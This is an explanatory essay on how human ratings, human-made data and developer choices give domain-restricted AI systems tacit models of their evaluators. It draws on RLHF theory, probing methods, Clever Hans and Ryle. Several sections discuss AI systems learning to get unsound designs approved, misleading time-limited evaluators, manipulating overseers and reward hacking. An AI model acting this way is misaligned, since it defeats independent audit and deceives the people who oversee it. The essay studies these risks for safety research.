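# How Human Feedback and Human-Made Data Bring Models of People into Domain-Restricted AI

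## Why some designers want AI that knows nothing about people

A restricted system is an AI system that its designers confine to a subject without people in it, such as mathematics, physics or a board game. Engineers build such systems mostly to improve reliability and reduce cost. Some AI safety researchers also want them because they think a powerful system would be easier to check, and less able to deceive anyone, if it never learned how people think. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on how it is trained, because people usually rate the outputs, write some of the training data and decide which version to keep. Any of this may give the system information about those people.

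*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper in favour of specialised models, proposes a model for structural analysis (working out how a structure bears its loads) that learns from validated physics simulations. The model could not handle questions outside that domain, which the paper considers an advantage because it leaves fewer chances to be confidently wrong about unfamiliar problems. The simulations contain no people, but people still choose which ones to run and validate them. If the developers then asked busy engineers to score the model's suggestions, and the engineers scored tidy, symmetrical frames slightly above ugly ones of equal strength, a model trained on those scores might learn something about the engineers as well as about frames.

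### How training works

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine how the trained network behaves. Programmers don't set the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. The trained network is a policy, which is a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs.

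Much of the evidence on human feedback comes from language models, which are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and it learns to predict how a text continues. The resulting model is fluent but not very helpful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a pretrained model continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model that has also gone through the second stage, post-training, answers in two sentences.

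Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one part of post-training. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, developers first use carefully prepared examples to teach the model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between different answers. Asking a person to score every output would cost too much, so developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these preferences and give any text a single score. Finally, the model produces a large batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

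The algorithm receives only the score, not the reasons for it. The same score produces the same adjustment whether labellers preferred an answer because it was true or because it was long and sounded confident. Selection pressure is this tendency of a training process to keep whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of why.

In some domains, outputs can be scored without a human labeller. A proof checker uses fixed rules to determine whether a proof is correct, and the rules of Go determine who won. Where such an exact checker exists, developers can reward the policy for passing it, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever scores outputs or decides which to keep, can therefore be a program, a paid rater, a user or a developer. The training loop is everything that changes the weights: the data, the evaluators, the reward model,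 the update rule and the developers' decisions about what to try next.

### Approval as evidence

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued that safety researchers should put more work into systems that do without models of people. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving of what looks good in the time available. By their definition, a human model captures these judging procedures. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people would approve of a described outcome, and a reward model is very close to that. The term is more useful if defined slightly more broadly, as information in a system about how people judge, reason, choose or err, in a form that affects what the system does.

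Their main example is a city that needs a mass transit system. Somebody has built a very capable general AI and wants it to design the network, but isn't certain it is safe. They run it in a sandbox on data for a made-up city, then on data for a much odder one. The AI produces sensible-looking designs, along with metrics and arguments in their favour. The city must then decide whether to go ahead.

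Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether reviewers can trust a design that looks good depends heavily on whether the system models people. If it has learned only about transit, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably looks good because it is good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it can get a bad design approved by making it look good. Where such designs are easier to produce than good ones, the reviewers should expect to see them. The errors favor designs that look good because the reviewers can't measure their real preferences directly, and they check the design with the same judgment that the system has learned to satisfy.

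The reasoning is Bayesian. An approval multiplies the odds that a design is sound by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{unsound})}.$$

Reviewers' approval can become much weaker evidence that a design is sound if the system learns what reviewers like. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the designs are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Sound designs are then 4.5 times as likely to be approved as unsound ones, and an approved design has about an 82% chance of being sound. If the system learns what reviewers like, so that its unsound designs also look good and reviewers approve 80% of them, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the chance to about 53%, barely above the 50% before review.

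Learning from people might also make the designs better. In this example, it would have to raise the share of sound designs from 50% to 80% just to restore the chance that an approved design is sound to 82%. Even then, nearly all of that confidence would come from the system's general record rather than from the review, and someone would still have to establish that record by another kind of check.

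Kumar and Garrabrant say the city has lost an independent audit. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the judgment used to audit them, so knowing one tells you more about the other. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the material, which raises the score but makes it a worse guide to what the student knows.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a language model's wrong outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the rate at which evaluators accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward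 model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Overall approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. A programming task with ten-minute reviews showed the same pattern, with approval up 14.3 points.

These figures are poor evidence for how large the effect is in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result, because they made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In the full critique, they say they do not question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, so the mechanism remains plausible.

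### From modelling to manipulating

The other main worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily hide activity from them or talk them into something, because it can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. This is why the paper claims that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space is the set of all systems a team might build, and a small design error can produce a neighbouring system instead of the intended one. A team that aims for a system which predicts what its users want could, through a fairly modest error, build one that uses the same predictions to steer them. A theorem prover with no information about users is much further from manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point with a toy case in which a bug flips the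 sign of the system's objective. If such a bug occurred, they would rather the objective were about puzzles than about anything close to human preferences.

This is plausible for rich models of people but much less so for thin ones. A spreadsheet that predicts how many commuters will take the 8:15 train contains information about people, but no bug will turn it into a system that manipulates them. "Close" could mean that a system that does one thing is likely to start doing the other, or that an overseer who examines the internals would struggle to tell the two apart. The argument seems stronger under the second meaning, because checking whether a system is processing anything about people at all should be easier than checking whether it is doing so for a bad purpose.

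Other proposals set different limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a narrow domain mainly as a limit on capability, and suggests that people might safely operate narrow agents if the limit makes loss of control unlikely enough. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes STEM AI, which would train only on science, engineering and mathematics, partly to make it less able to trick people. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes an AI barred from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows, which the entry calls a very severe restriction. A commenter there says it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant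 acknowledge that it is hard to specify useful tasks without modelling people, and that modelling people may simply be the best way to achieve good performance.

One requirement in the Arbital entry is a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human or anything else that humans have partly affected. Humans have partly affected almost everything developers train AI on. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this, writing that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them.

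### Three channels and a four-step argument

Information about people can enter the structural-analysis model in three ways. The first is ratings, such as those from the engineers who score symmetrical frames a little too high. The second is human-made data. If the developers add a library of existing bridges to the simulations, the model will pick up the habits of the people who drew them, including habits that come more from ease of drawing than from structural soundness. The third is the developers' choice among versions of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. If one version suggests a strange-looking lattice, and the team takes it for a malfunction and goes back to debugging, then even without any ratings, the team's sense of what looks strange has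 helped decide which version it keeps.

The thesis that restricted systems acquire models of people anyway can then be set out as follows.

1. Human judgments depend partly on traits of the judge, and not only on the thing judged.
2. Selection keeps whatever behaviour the judgments favour.
3. So the trained behaviour carries information about the judge.
4. Carrying that information amounts to having a tacit model of the judge, that is, a human model that affects behaviour although the system cannot state it.

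Steps 1 to 3 are claims about statistics and cause, and ordinary measurement bears on them. For step 1, Wen and colleagues report a useful pair of numbers from their programming task. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct, and at 0.63 with one another. If correctness were the only thing that made evaluators agree, the correlation between two of them should be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The rest has to come from something else that they share, and a pilot study suggests what. Evaluators relied heavily on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so a program that handles easy cases and fails on hard ones would get past most of them. (The bugs in the training setup affect this comparison only through the choice of programs to judge.)

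Step 2 follows from how the algorithm uses scores, though selection can only keep behaviour that turns up. Step 3 rests on comparing two training runs of the same network, one scored by engineers who like symmetry and the other by engineers who don't. If the two policies differ, a stranger who looked only at the frames could make a decent guess at who had done the scoring. Where an exact checker does all the scoring, the scores don't reflect any rater's taste, though the data or the choice of version still may.

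Step 4 needs a different kind of support, which repeating the experiment with more engineers will not provide. A worn stair carries information about the feet that climbed it, but nobody says the stair has a model of feet. Likewise, a tendency towards symmetrical frames appears to be a fact about frames. Anyone who calls it a model of engineers has to say what counts as having a model, because there are degrees, from behaviour that merely fits the judge to a system that can say what it knows. They then have to show that something inside the network meets that standard.

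The two worries about human models depend on different steps. The audit argument depends only on steps 1 to 3. If the model favours symmetrical frames because the reviewers do, the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence, whether or not anything in the network represents a reviewer. Manipulation requires much more. A preference for symmetry does not help a system persuade an engineer of anything. To exploit people in a new situation, the system needs information about them that it can use outside the cases where it was rewarded.

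## What counts as a tacit model of an evaluator

A structural-analysis model that has learned its raters' preference for symmetrical frames may simply favour symmetry, or it may contain something that tracks what the raters like and guides its choice of frame. The two can look identical from the outside until the raters change.

A system can have a model of its evaluator to four degrees: fit, encoding, use and statement. Fit means its behaviour matches the evaluator. Encoding means a researcher can read the evaluator's traits from the system's internal activity. Use means changing the activity that encodes those traits changes the system's behaviour. Statement means the system can describe those traits in words.

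### Four grades and their tests

Fit is a statistical relation, and mutual information measures it. Let $T$ be a trait of the evaluators and $B$ a feature of the trained system's behaviour. Then

$$I(B;T)=\sum_{b,t} p(b,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,t)}{p(b)\,p(t)}.$$

The fraction compares how often a behaviour and a trait occur together with how often they would if they were independent. When they are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0.

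Imagine that a team trains many copies of the frame model, half with raters who like symmetry and half with raters who don't, and then takes one frame from each copy. The shares might come out like this:

| | Symmetrical frame | Asymmetrical frame |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who like symmetry | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Raters who don't | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If raters and frames were unrelated, every cell would hold 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.25) + 2 × 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. The maximum here is 1 bit, which would mean that a single frame always identifies the kind of raters. At 0.28 bits, someone who sees only one frame can identify them correctly 80% of the time. With ten frames from the same copy, this rises to about 98%, if each copy draws its frames independently at these rates.

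The calculation needs evaluators who differ. If every copy had the same raters, $T$ would have only one value and the mutual information would be zero, whatever the model had learned from them. Fit can therefore be measured only by comparing training runs, not from one finished model. The comparison must also hold everything else constant. If bridge engineers like symmetry, crane engineers don't, and symmetry suits bridges, then raters and frames will be correlated even where an exact checker did all the scoring. Assigning raters to copies at random removes this problem.

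Encoding concerns the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers its units produce while it works on an input. A probe takes those numbers and guesses some property. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, writes the information that the activity $h$ carries about a property $Z$ as

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activity, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. The probe's expected error on fresh examples, in a measure called cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Subtracting that error from $H(Z)$ therefore gives a minimum for the information. If half the reviewers like symmetry, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an error of 0.6 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.4. A probe that fails shows much less, because a better probe might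 have succeeded.

A probe's success also has to be compared with a baseline. A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe may find the property there. If the design brief names the client, for instance, a probe might recover the client's taste from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers therefore train a second probe on an untrained network with the same architecture, and attribute only the difference in the probes' performance to training.

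Evaluators are also hard to probe for, because a probe needs a property that varies from one input to the next, and raters who finished scoring months ago are the same for every input. Researchers could instead probe for the raters' likely verdict on each frame. But sound frames tend to win approval, so a probe that only detects soundness will still predict approval fairly well. The informative cases are tidy frames that are weak and ugly frames that are strong, because the raters' verdicts on these don't match the frames' soundness.

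Some work on neural networks goes no further than this grade. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong form of the assumption behind probing, under which a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the usual objection, that correlations are easy to find. A network may carry information that never affects its output.

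The test for use is to change the internal variable and see whether the behaviour changes. Harding's version reduces the information about $Z$, leaves the activity otherwise as it was, and checks whether the system does its task less well. Both halves are hard. Nobody knows in what form the later layers pick up the information, so erasing what one probe finds may leave the same information intact in another form. Harding therefore requires the intervention $a$ to make every successful probe $g$ less certain, among those that are plausible stand-ins for the later layers:

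$$H\big(g(a(h))\big)>H\big(g(h)\big).$$

The same numbers also encode many other properties, so an intervention meant to erase the reviewers' taste might damage information about loads. The frames would then get worse because of that damage rather than because the taste was erased.

A more direct intervention sets the variable to a chosen value, for example by shifting the model's activity toward what it would be for a reviewer who hates symmetry. If the frames then become lopsided, the variable affects the design. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on a chess-playing model. A probe distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding or subtracting a skill pattern in the model's activity changed how often it won.

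Questioning a system tests whether it can state its model of an evaluator, but a true answer isn't enough to pass. A language model might say that raters like confident answers because its training text included an article about raters, while its own confident tone has an unrelated cause. Questioning it again after intervening on the variable would help, since an answer that draws on the variable should change along with the behaviour. A model that outputs only frames can't answer at all, so any model of people it has is tacit.

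### An orchid, a key and a horse

Bee orchids (*Ophrys*) rely on male insects that try to mate with their flowers and carry off the pollen. In one species, according to *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, the flower has a blue sheen like the female wasp's wings and reddish hairs like those on her body. Scent matters at least as much as appearance. In *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008) found at least traces of alkenes, the compounds that often imitate the female's scent, in 18 of 20 related species. They infer that the ancestors of bee orchids made alkenes before any mimicry evolved, so the insects' preferences could act on compounds the flowers already produced.

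*Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* reports that the flowers of each sexually deceptive species attract almost exclusively the males of one insect species or a few close relatives. A chemist with a good library of insect scents could probably identify the pollinator from the flower's scent. Yet the plant has no nervous system, and nothing in it responds to the insect's state of mind. A male usually loses interest after a few unsatisfying minutes, as *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* describes, and the flower has no way to draw him back.

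Encoding requires activity that varies with the case in hand, and the orchid has no activity that varies with the insect judging it. One could object that the orchid's genes carry the information, and that the plant also passes the test for use because altering a scent gene would change which insects come. But the gene is the same whichever insect lands. A trained network's weights are likewise fixed before the work begins, so a frame model's built-in lean towards symmetry doesn't count as encoding its raters.

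A locksmith who has only a key can work out the height of every pin in its lock, so across many pairs of keys and locks, the mutual information is about as high as it can be. Few people would call the key a model of the lock, though, because its notches push the pins and nothing in the lock uses them to find out where the pins are. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, to make the general point that a system can have high mutual information with something without any state that represents it, meaning a state whose content affects what the system does next.

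Purpose doesn't quite explain the difference. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that a rock and a thermometer both convey information, and that a natural response is to say that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. But a key, which somebody cut to match the lock, also has a function, which is to open a door. Similarly, developers train the frame model to design frames, not to represent engineers. If it does represent them, the evidence will have to come from how it works.

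The possibility of error is a better clue that a network models its evaluator. A key can't be wrong about a lock, since a key that doesn't turn is just the key to another door. Harding makes the possibility of error a criterion of representation, arguing that representations should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, on the view that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Either way, errors are useful evidence. If a network mistakes a reviewer who is indifferent to symmetry for one who loves it, and designs accordingly, the mistake suggests that something inside the network stands for the reviewer. The test for use produces such a mistake deliberately by setting the variable to the wrong value.

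Clever Hans is a harder case than either. Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, spent about four years teaching him arithmetic, reading and music. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, and he was usually right, even when strangers asked the questions. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), varied what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see it, but in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 out of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

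Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly couldn't. His accuracy held up to a distance of about three and a half metres and was gone beyond four and a half. (Von Osten, who carried out most of the distance tests, thought they concerned the horse's hearing.)

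Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward to watch his hoof, and stopped when they jerked their heads up slightly at the right number. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. When he told Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. This test separates the correct answer from the questioner's signal, just as a tidy but weak frame separates soundness from approval.

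Pfungst's account of how the horse's habit arose resembles training by ratings. Von Osten rewarded correct taps with bread and carrots. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from exercise to exercise, but he always straightened involuntarily at the last tap, and a horse that stopped at that movement got the carrot. He meant to reward arithmetic. Neither he nor the other questioners had noticed the movement, and Pfungst noticed his own only after he had spotted von Osten's. Interviewing raters about what they reward could therefore miss the trait that a system has come to depend on.

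Of the grades, Hans clearly had fit. Pfungst manipulated the cue and nothing inside the horse, but a signal that travels from eye to hoof has to pass through the animal, so it seems safe to infer some internal variable. What it represented is less certain. A raised arm or placard also stopped him, so the variable seems to have carried information about upward movement near the questioner but not about what the questioner believed. Even such a limited model of the evaluator can ruin an audit. Hans convinced a mathematics teacher and many visitors because they knew the answers when they tested him and so could give him the cue.

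Hans also differs from the frame model in that he watched his evaluator while answering. A network that receives only loads and spans gets no information about its evaluator's reactions. If its input includes the client's name and comments on earlier designs, it could in principle learn to respond to cues from its evaluator, as Hans did.

### Skill without an explanation

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) gives reasons to say that a system that exploits a judge it can't describe may need no factual knowledge of that judge. Ryle argues against the idea that doing something intelligently means first considering true propositions about it and then acting on them. People can apply a proposition well or badly, and if applying it well required considering a further proposition, there would be no end to it. Ryle imagines a stupid chess player who learns every maxim that a clever one can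 offer, recites them on demand and still plays stupidly. In terms of the four grades, this player has statement without use, so the grades don't form a simple ladder.

Ryle gives persuading juries as an example of knowing how. An advocate who regularly wins them over has the skill whether or not he can list what jurors like. Ryle anticipates the reply that such a person knows the rules "implicitly", and dismisses it as an evasion that assumes all skill is knowledge of facts. His objection would also apply to the idea of a tacit model if it meant a hidden list of facts about the raters.

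But Ryle doesn't credit every successful performer with intelligence. A drilled circus seal does complicated tricks by blind habit, whereas a recruit who learns to read maps also learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. Hans, who tapped to 14 for a sum that came to 7, is like the seal. Ryle applies a similar standard to facts. A man may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley and yet, when told how far a village on the way is from Henley, be unable to say how far it is from Oxford. He has the fact but can't apply it to this new problem. Ryle's standard is stricter than the test for use, because an intervention may show that a variable affects one kind of choice without showing that the information is available for new problems. A system would need information available in that way to manipulate anyone.

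A defender of inner models might answer that a probe can find the evaluator's taste inside the network, so the facts were already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that appeals to mental representations beg the question against Ryle, because the dispute is about whether such representations are what makes a performance intelligent. That seems right about the concept of knowing how, but an engineer can accept it and still want to know which variable to monitor.

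The use of "tacit" here comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the remark that people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may be entirely wrong about how he does it. Polanyi cites experiments in which people briefly saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They soon came to expect the shock after those syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned. In other experiments, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

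If this carries over to machines, questioning is a poor way to rule out a human model. A system could depend heavily on what its raters like and, without any deceit, give a false answer about it. Polanyi also observes that an outsider can sometimes identify what the performer can't, as when motion studies identify the muscular acts that make up a skill. Probes might do something similar for a network. The comparison is limited because Polanyi describes a person who relies on some things while attending to others. A tacit model requires only that the system can't report it, so the frame model need not attend to anything.

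Daniel Dennett went further than either with the idea of competence without comprehension. He argues that natural selection produces organisms that do things for good reasons they never grasp. The orchid smells like a female insect for a reason, but no orchid has ever understood it, and nobody knew it until biologists worked out what the scent was for. Similarly, a trained system can become very good at pleasing a judge without any understanding of the judge, and its skill is then explained by what the judge rewarded.

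### Whether fit is enough

Step 4 of the argument about restricted systems was that carrying information about an evaluator amounts to having a tacit model of the evaluator. On a liberal view, fitting the evaluator counts as having a model of it, so the step is true almost by definition. On a strict view, a system has a model only if some internal variable stands for the evaluator and the system uses that variable, which makes step 4 a bad inference, as the example of the key shows.

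The best argument for the liberal view comes from auditing. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns about losing an independent audit, and that loss requires only that a system's outputs fit what reviewers approve of. A bad transit network harms a city just as much whether the AI explicitly modeled its reviewers or merely leaned towards designs they approve of. Researchers can also measure fit from outside, without guessing how the AI stores information. The strict standard requires them to find a variable that represents the reviewers, and a failed search is only weak evidence that there isn't one. A company could truthfully report that it had found no model of its reviewers while its system kept getting bad designs past them.

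If carrying information about people is enough to count as having a model of them, then models are everywhere. An office chair carries a good deal of information about human backs, because generations of buyers have chosen chairs that suited them. By that standard, it is no surprise that a domain-restricted system has a human model too, and hardly a reason for alarm.

The strict view helps predict what a model will do when its evaluators change. Suppose two frame models both produce symmetrical designs for engineers who like them, and the office then hires engineers who prefer asymmetry and say so in their briefs. The model that has only fit will keep producing symmetrical frames. The model that uses a variable for the reviewer's taste may start to produce asymmetrical ones without any further training. Measurements of fit from before the change can't distinguish the two models, and the difference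 matters a great deal to anyone worried about manipulation. *Thoughts on Human Models* itself seems to require something closer to the strict view when it discusses bugs, because there it calls for low mutual information between human preferences and the system's knowledge, not just its outputs.

The weak point of the strict view is the phrase "stands for the evaluator". A variable that tracks what looks tidy to people could agree with one that tracks geometrical symmetry on every frame anyone has tried. Interventions on the two would then have the same effect. Only unusual cases would distinguish them, such as a frame that is symmetrical on paper but looks crooked from the street. With Hans, too, it took an unusual case, a raised placard, to show that the cue wasn't specifically a head. A verdict that a system models its evaluator is therefore limited by the range of cases tested.

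It seems best to choose the standard according to the worry. For the audit worry, fit caused by training is enough, and a bias towards the raters' taste already counts as a human model in the broad sense. The manipulation worry requires at least that the system use the model, and probably that it use the model across new problems, as Ryle would require. Fit doesn't establish such use, although there are theorems on when success requires a model. The later sections therefore give the strongest standard that each finding meets.

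## How selection by ratings transfers information about the raters

Suppose a restricted system answers engineers' questions about whether a frame will carry its load, and a panel of other engineers rates the answers. The developers want the ratings to make the answers more accurate, but the ratings also pass on the panel's other preferences about answers. For the standard form of RLHF, one can calculate how much they pass on.

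### What training aims at

For a given question, the starting policy $\pi_0$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability, and the reward model gives it a score $r(y)$ that reflects the raters' preferences. Training looks for a new policy $\pi$ with a high average score. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, partly because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and partly because the policy might otherwise collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises

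$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a small $\beta$ lets the ratings change more. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

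The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the quantity to be maximised into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

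Suppose the system gives three kinds of answer to the engineers' question, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Answer | Share before | Score | Factor exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and hesitant | 0.60 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.26 |
| Correct and confident | 0.10 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 0.32 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24.5 | 0.43 |

Training lowers the share of correct answers from 0.70 to 0.57 and raises the share of confident ones from 0.40 to 0.74. Yet the panel never preferred an answer for being wrong, and it scored correct, confident answers highest. Accuracy falls because the starting policy seldom gives such answers, and most of its confident answers are wrong. A policy that always gave the best answer would score 1.0, but a penalty of 0.58 for moving away from the starting policy would reduce its net score to 0.42. The starting policy incurs no penalty and nets 0.64, while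 the optimal policy nets 0.71.

### Recovering the scores

The formula also works backwards. Someone who has both policies and knows $\beta$ can calculate

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

In the example, the first term is −0.21 for correct and hesitant answers, 0.29 for correct and confident ones, and 0.09 for wrong and confident ones. The differences between these values exactly match those between the original scores, although the values themselves don't. Confidence raised the score of correct answers by 0.5, and correctness raised the score of confident answers by 0.2. A stranger to the panel can therefore work out that it valued confidence two and a half times as much as correctness. Without knowing $\beta$, the stranger couldn't recover the scale but could still work out that ratio.

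Direct preference optimisation, the training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, relies on this identity. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big)}.$$

The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so developers can replace each score with the log-ratio of the two policies and fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. The policy itself then serves as the reward model, as Rafailov and colleagues indicate in their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Each update raises the probability of the answer the rater chose and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank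 the pair wrongly.

Even a slight preference among raters can change which answer the system usually gives. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap of 0.3 between a wrong, confident answer and a correct, hesitant one means that raters choose the wrong answer in 57% of comparisons. Before training, the system gave the correct answer twice as often as the wrong one. After training, it gives the wrong answer about five times for every three times it gives the correct one.

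The constant hides how generous the raters are. If a generous panel gives every answer to a question one point more than a strict panel does, both produce the same policy, because the extra point cancels. But if the gap between two panels' scores varies from answer to answer on any question, their optimal policies must differ, as long as the starting policy gives those answers some probability. For optimal policies, this proves step 3 of the argument for restricted systems, that the trained behaviour carries information about the judge. The proof doesn't depend on the answers being language, so it also holds for frames, proofs or chess moves.

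The theorem establishes only fit. It gives no reason to expect a variable inside the network that stands for the panel. Nor is the trained policy enough by itself to recover the scores, since a stranger who saw only the final shares couldn't tell whether the raters liked confidence or the system was confident to begin with. (That bears on where the information is stored.)

### If raters reward only quality

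A sceptic might reply that competent raters score only quality, so the recovered scores describe frames rather than engineers. This is true of some panels. Suppose the panel in the example still gave 0.2 for correctness but nothing for confidence. The share of correct answers would then rise from 0.70 to 0.84, while confidence would fall from 0.40 to 0.28 because most confident answers were wrong. Any other panel that scored this way would produce the same policy, so the policy would carry no information about which panel did the scoring. An exact checker comes close to scoring only correctness.

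Human raters detect quality imperfectly, even if it is all they care about. If a panel picks the sounder of two frames 95% of the time, training on its choices multiplies the sounder frame's odds by 19 when $\beta$ is 1, compared with 3 for a panel that picks it 75% of the time. Both panels want the same thing, but the resulting policies differ in a way that shows how reliable each panel was.

Random rating errors do little harm beyond weakening the effect of training, but errors that all the raters share are worse. If nobody on the panel has time to check for buckling, a frame that will buckle scores as well as an otherwise identical one that won't, so training does nothing to remove the flaw. If frames that use less material but buckle more easily also look more elegant, training will favour them.

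Some direct evidence also counts against the sceptic. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task agreed with one another more than the correctness of the programs could explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. If ratings depended only on what people were rating, removing some of the raters would mostly remove noise.

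However, this effect is easier to find in judgments of harm, because people disagree about values far more than about whether a beam will hold. We therefore can't use the 18.6% figure to predict what would happen with engineers. How much a policy learns about its raters should depend on how much they can check and, where they can't check, on how far their taste differs from quality.

### The Price equation

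The change in the share of confident answers follows a rule that biologists have used since 1970. George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, published it in *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970). Let $z$ be a trait, $w$ the fitness of whatever has the trait, and $\Delta z$ the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. The average trait then changes by

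$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The first term is selection, which increases a trait that correlates with high fitness. The second is transmission, which covers changes between parent and offspring.

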